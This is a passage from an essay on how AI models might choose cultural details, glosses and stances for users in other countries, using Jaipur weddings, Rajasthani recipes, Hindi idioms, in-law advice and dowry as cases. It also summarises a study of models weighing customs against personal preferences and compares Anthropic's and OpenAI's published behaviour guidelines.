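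| Request | Content | Stance | Glosses | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A story about a wedding in Jaipur | Jaipur's | A narrator from Jaipur | A few, worked into the scene | Write it and state the assumptions |
| A recipe from Rajasthan | Original ingredients, with substitutes beside them | Plain instructions | What each unfamiliar ingredient does | Answer and mark the substitutes |
| A proverb in a Hindi novel | The image stays if the story uses it | The character's own | Usually none | Ask once for the whole book |
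| A picture book set in Jaipur | Jaipur's, chosen to need little explanation | A child who lives there | Mostly in the pictures | Write it and tell the adult the assumptions |
| Advice about in-laws in Jaipur | This family's habits, as far as the user knows them | Openly an outsider | Customs that might explain the conflict | Ask, then advise |
| A story involving dowry | Jaipur's, including its disagreements | Characters who disagree | What the law says, if a character would mention it | Write it |

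#### The wedding in Jaipur

The starting rule suits this case best. For the user in Ohio, the story might open like this:

> The baraat was forty minutes late. The groom was somewhere past the gas station, sitting on a hired mare while his cousins danced in front of it, and Meera's uncle had stopped hiding his annoyance. Her mother told the boys to leave the kachoris alone until the groom's side had eaten.

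The second sentence shows what a baraat is without defining it. The kachoris need no explanation, because the reader can tell that they are food. Even an Indian user may not know the wedding customs of Jaipur. For a user in Madurai, the model would write "petrol pump" instead of "gas station", but the user might want nearly as much help with the mare, since a Tamil groom doesn't usually arrive on one.

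Asking first isn't worth the trouble, since the user can read a draft in two minutes and then request a Muslim family or a poorer one. But if the model applied the formula to each request separately, it would pick whichever family suited the most readers, and thousands of users would get stories about the same well-off Hindu family. Choosing at random among believable families would be better, so that the stories vary as the city's families do.

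#### A recipe with ingredients the user can't buy

Ker sangri is a Rajasthani dish of desert berries and the dried pods of the khejri tree. Both are hard to find in Youngstown, so if the model follows the starting rule and lists only those ingredients, the user gets an accurate recipe but can't make the dish. The rule fails here because the user has to act on the content.

If the model replaced the berries with capers and the pods with green beans without saying so, the user could make dinner but would come away with a false idea of what people eat in Rajasthan. The model can instead list both the original ingredients and the substitutes, and warn that the substitutes will change the taste. Listing both also helps if the model is wrong about what the user can buy, since an Indian grocer in Cleveland may well stock the pods.

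When a dish depends on an ingredient the user can't get, the most useful answer may be another dish from the same cuisine. If the user wants to cook Rajasthani food, for example, the model could suggest gatte ki sabzi, gram-flour dumplings in a yogurt sauce, because its ingredients are much easier to find. The user then gets a dish that people in Rajasthan cook, without substitutes.

#### A proverb in a novel

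Suppose an editor in Ohio wants a Hindi novel translated into English. In one scene, an uncle looks at one small tray of sweets for two hundred guests and says, "Oont ke munh mein jeera", literally "a cumin seed in a camel's mouth". The phrase is a common way to say that something is far too little.

The starting rule supports two answers here. The camel is part of the content, so it should stay, but the phrase is also a convention of Hindi that people use without picturing a camel, so the translation should use an English convention instead. The choice depends on whether the story uses the image. If the aunt replies that this camel has eaten enough already, the translation needs the camel. If nobody takes it up, "That won't go far" conveys the uncle's ordinary remark in ordinary English. "A drop in the bucket" would also work, but an idiom from baseball would make him sound American.

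The effect of literally translated idioms also builds up over a book, and a model that decides each sentence separately won't account for this. One phrase like "a cumin seed in a camel's mouth" is vivid, and most readers will guess what it means. If the translation keeps forty such phrases, people in Jaipur will seem to speak in proverbs, which is the quaintness Robinson objected to in the Spanish saying about the handkerchief.

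Asking the editor whether idioms should read smoothly or keep their images is worthwhile here, though it wouldn't be for a single sentence. One answer improves hundreds of lines, and the benefit grows with the length of the book while the burden of asking, c, stays the same.

#### A picture book for small children

By the starting rule, four-year-olds in Ohio should get the most glosses because they know the least about Jaipur, but they are also the least able to sit through an explanation. The model therefore has to choose content that doesn't need glosses.

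A children's book about a north Indian wedding can keep the wedding in India and still appeal to a child in Youngstown, Ohio. At many of these weddings, the bride's younger relatives steal the groom's shoes and make him pay to get them back, which a child can enjoy without any help. A book about the stolen shoes would be more accurate than one about elephants and easier to follow than one about the marriage rites.

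Small children enjoy picture books about lions and submarines they have never seen, so unfamiliarity alone seems a weak reason to replace the setting. A stronger worry is that this may be the first picture of India a child sees. Unlike an adult, a four-year-old may know nothing else about the country to compare with a palace and an elephant. The pictures should therefore include plastic chairs, a scooter and a cousin filming on a phone.

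The adult who reads the book aloud can explain a lot, so a note at the back on how to pronounce "baraat" would be useful. If the child has grandparents in Jaipur, the book may be meant to teach Hindi words, and then it should include more of them. The model can tell the adult what it assumed without putting this in the book.

#### Advice about a family in another culture

The user in Ohio writes that her husband's mother in Jaipur expects them to stay in the family home for a three-week visit. The user would rather stay in a hotel. If the model follows the starting rule, it will probably explain that Indian families expect relatives to stay with them. This may be true of Indian families in general, but she is asking about her mother-in-law.

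Borah and colleagues built 318,720 conflicts of this kind from two existing collections of customs. In each, one or both of the two people involved would rather ignore a custom, and the model must either follow the custom or allow the preference.

The six models differed widely. Mistral 7B almost always followed the custom, even when neither person wanted to. Llama 3.1 8B allowed the preference most often, followed by GPT-5.4-mini. Instruction tuning had made Llama more permissive and Mistral stricter, so training has no single effect to correct. Models were strictest when both people came from the same country and more permissive with foreigners. The country of the setting shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for the people's age and 0.7% for their gender.

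The kind of preference mattered too. Models most readily allowed preferences about taste, style or identity, followed by those about health, diet or safety and those about speaking directly, and least readily allowed those about comfort, habit or convenience. The user might therefore get different advice for the same situation if she wrote "I need privacy" instead of "a hotel would be easier".

Borah and colleagues also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about 63 of these situations. Participants said what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate. Brazilians and Indians allowed the preference more often for themselves than they considered appropriate, while Americans and South Africans allowed it less often, though these gaps were modest. The country where the situation took place predicted people's answers better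 than their own country did.

When the models answered the same survey questions, GPT-5.4-mini matched the majority's choice most often. It was also the best at telling which situations divided people, but no model did this well, and its correlation was only 0.24. Llama and GPT-5.4-mini, the most permissive models in the main test, still chose the custom more often than people did. Mistral, the strictest in that test, came close to people's overall rate, so a model's strictness seems to depend a lot on the form of the question.

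The test has only two options, and GPT-4o wrote the preferences. In a real family, the couple could compromise by spending the first week in the house, or the husband could ask his mother what she wants, since she may be dreading three weeks of guests. Before giving advice, the model should ask what the mother has said and how the family usually takes a refusal. The user knows the answers and can give them in the conversation. If they suggest threats or confinement, the model should put the user's safety ahead of any custom.

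#### A practice the user finds wrong

The user says she finds dowry barbaric and asks for a wedding story in which Meera's parents give the groom's family a car. The model could leave out the car to please her, or make everyone in the story share her disgust. It could also present the car as a charming tradition, out of mistaken respect for Jaipur's customs.

The starting rule doesn't work here because people in Jaipur don't share a single set of terms. The model can keep the car in the story and let Meera's father and her cousin argue over whether it is a gift or dowry. The story is the user's, so her opinion can determine what it is about, and she may want Meera to call off the wedding, but her opinion doesn't change what people in Jaipur think.

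A model can check its decision by reversing the request. Suppose a user in Jaipur asks for a story about a family in Youngstown that moves a grandmother into a nursing home, which the user calls shameful. The story should include the daughter's reasons, and her brother might say they should have taken their mother in. If the model patiently justifies the nursing home but condemns the car given as dowry, or the other way round, it should have a reason that doesn't depend on which culture is its own. One possible reason is that dowry is illegal in India, while nursing homes are legal in Ohio.

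### What developers' published rules say

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents about how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which it uses to train Claude, covers part of the conventions layer. Under it, Claude should reply in the user's language by default. If a business has told Claude to respond only in formal English and a user writes in French, Claude should consider whether the business wanted formal language or wanted English even for users who write in other languages. If it can't tell, it might reply formally in both English and French.

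Under the constitution, Claude should also look for the most plausible reading of a request, avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous. But Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid needless clarifying questions in simple tasks. This guidance fits the third step of the procedure, though it leaves the model to decide when a question is needed.

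Claude's constitution includes unstated standards among the things a helpful model should attend to, such as a programmer's wish to keep code in the same programming language. It says Claude's ethics should be "culturally savvy" and that what people consider appropriate on controversial subjects may vary across regions and cultures. It also warns that a model talking with so many people could make those people's views more alike. But it has no rule for which culture's names, food or manners to use when a prompt doesn't specify them.

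According to Askell and Carlsmith, a model that explains what a tarot card means isn't deceiving anyone about whether tarot works, because the context makes the framework clear. They advise more care where a practice could do harm. By the same reasoning, in the dowry case a model could explain why the family calls the car a gift without endorsing the custom, and it would have good reason to mention the law.

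The lack of a specific rule is partly deliberate. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, because rules often fail in situations that nobody anticipated, as with Gemini's soldiers. But they accept that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, and they favour rules where mistakes have very serious consequences. That standard supports a rule for emergency numbers but not for wedding stories. Under a related rule in the constitution, Claude should by default refer users to relevant emergency services, or give basic safety information, when a life is at risk, whatever a business has instructed. The relevant service is presumably the one that can reach the user, so Claude may still have to work out which country the user is in.

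OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) announces a version organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend and prefer. CAPRI measures this skill.

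Newsroom America also reports a new default on following relevant social norms. In a story about Jaipur, the relevant norms for the guests are surely Jaipur's. An email from an employee in Ohio to a supervisor in Tokyo is a harder case, because both the sender's and the reader's norms are relevant and may conflict over whether to apologise.

A developer that wanted to be more specific could publish a rule such as "If a request names a place, the details come from that place. Explanations, spelling and units suit the reader. If people will act on the answer, the model names the country it covers." Outsiders could test it by sending the same request from Ohio, Madurai and Jaipur and checking which details change.
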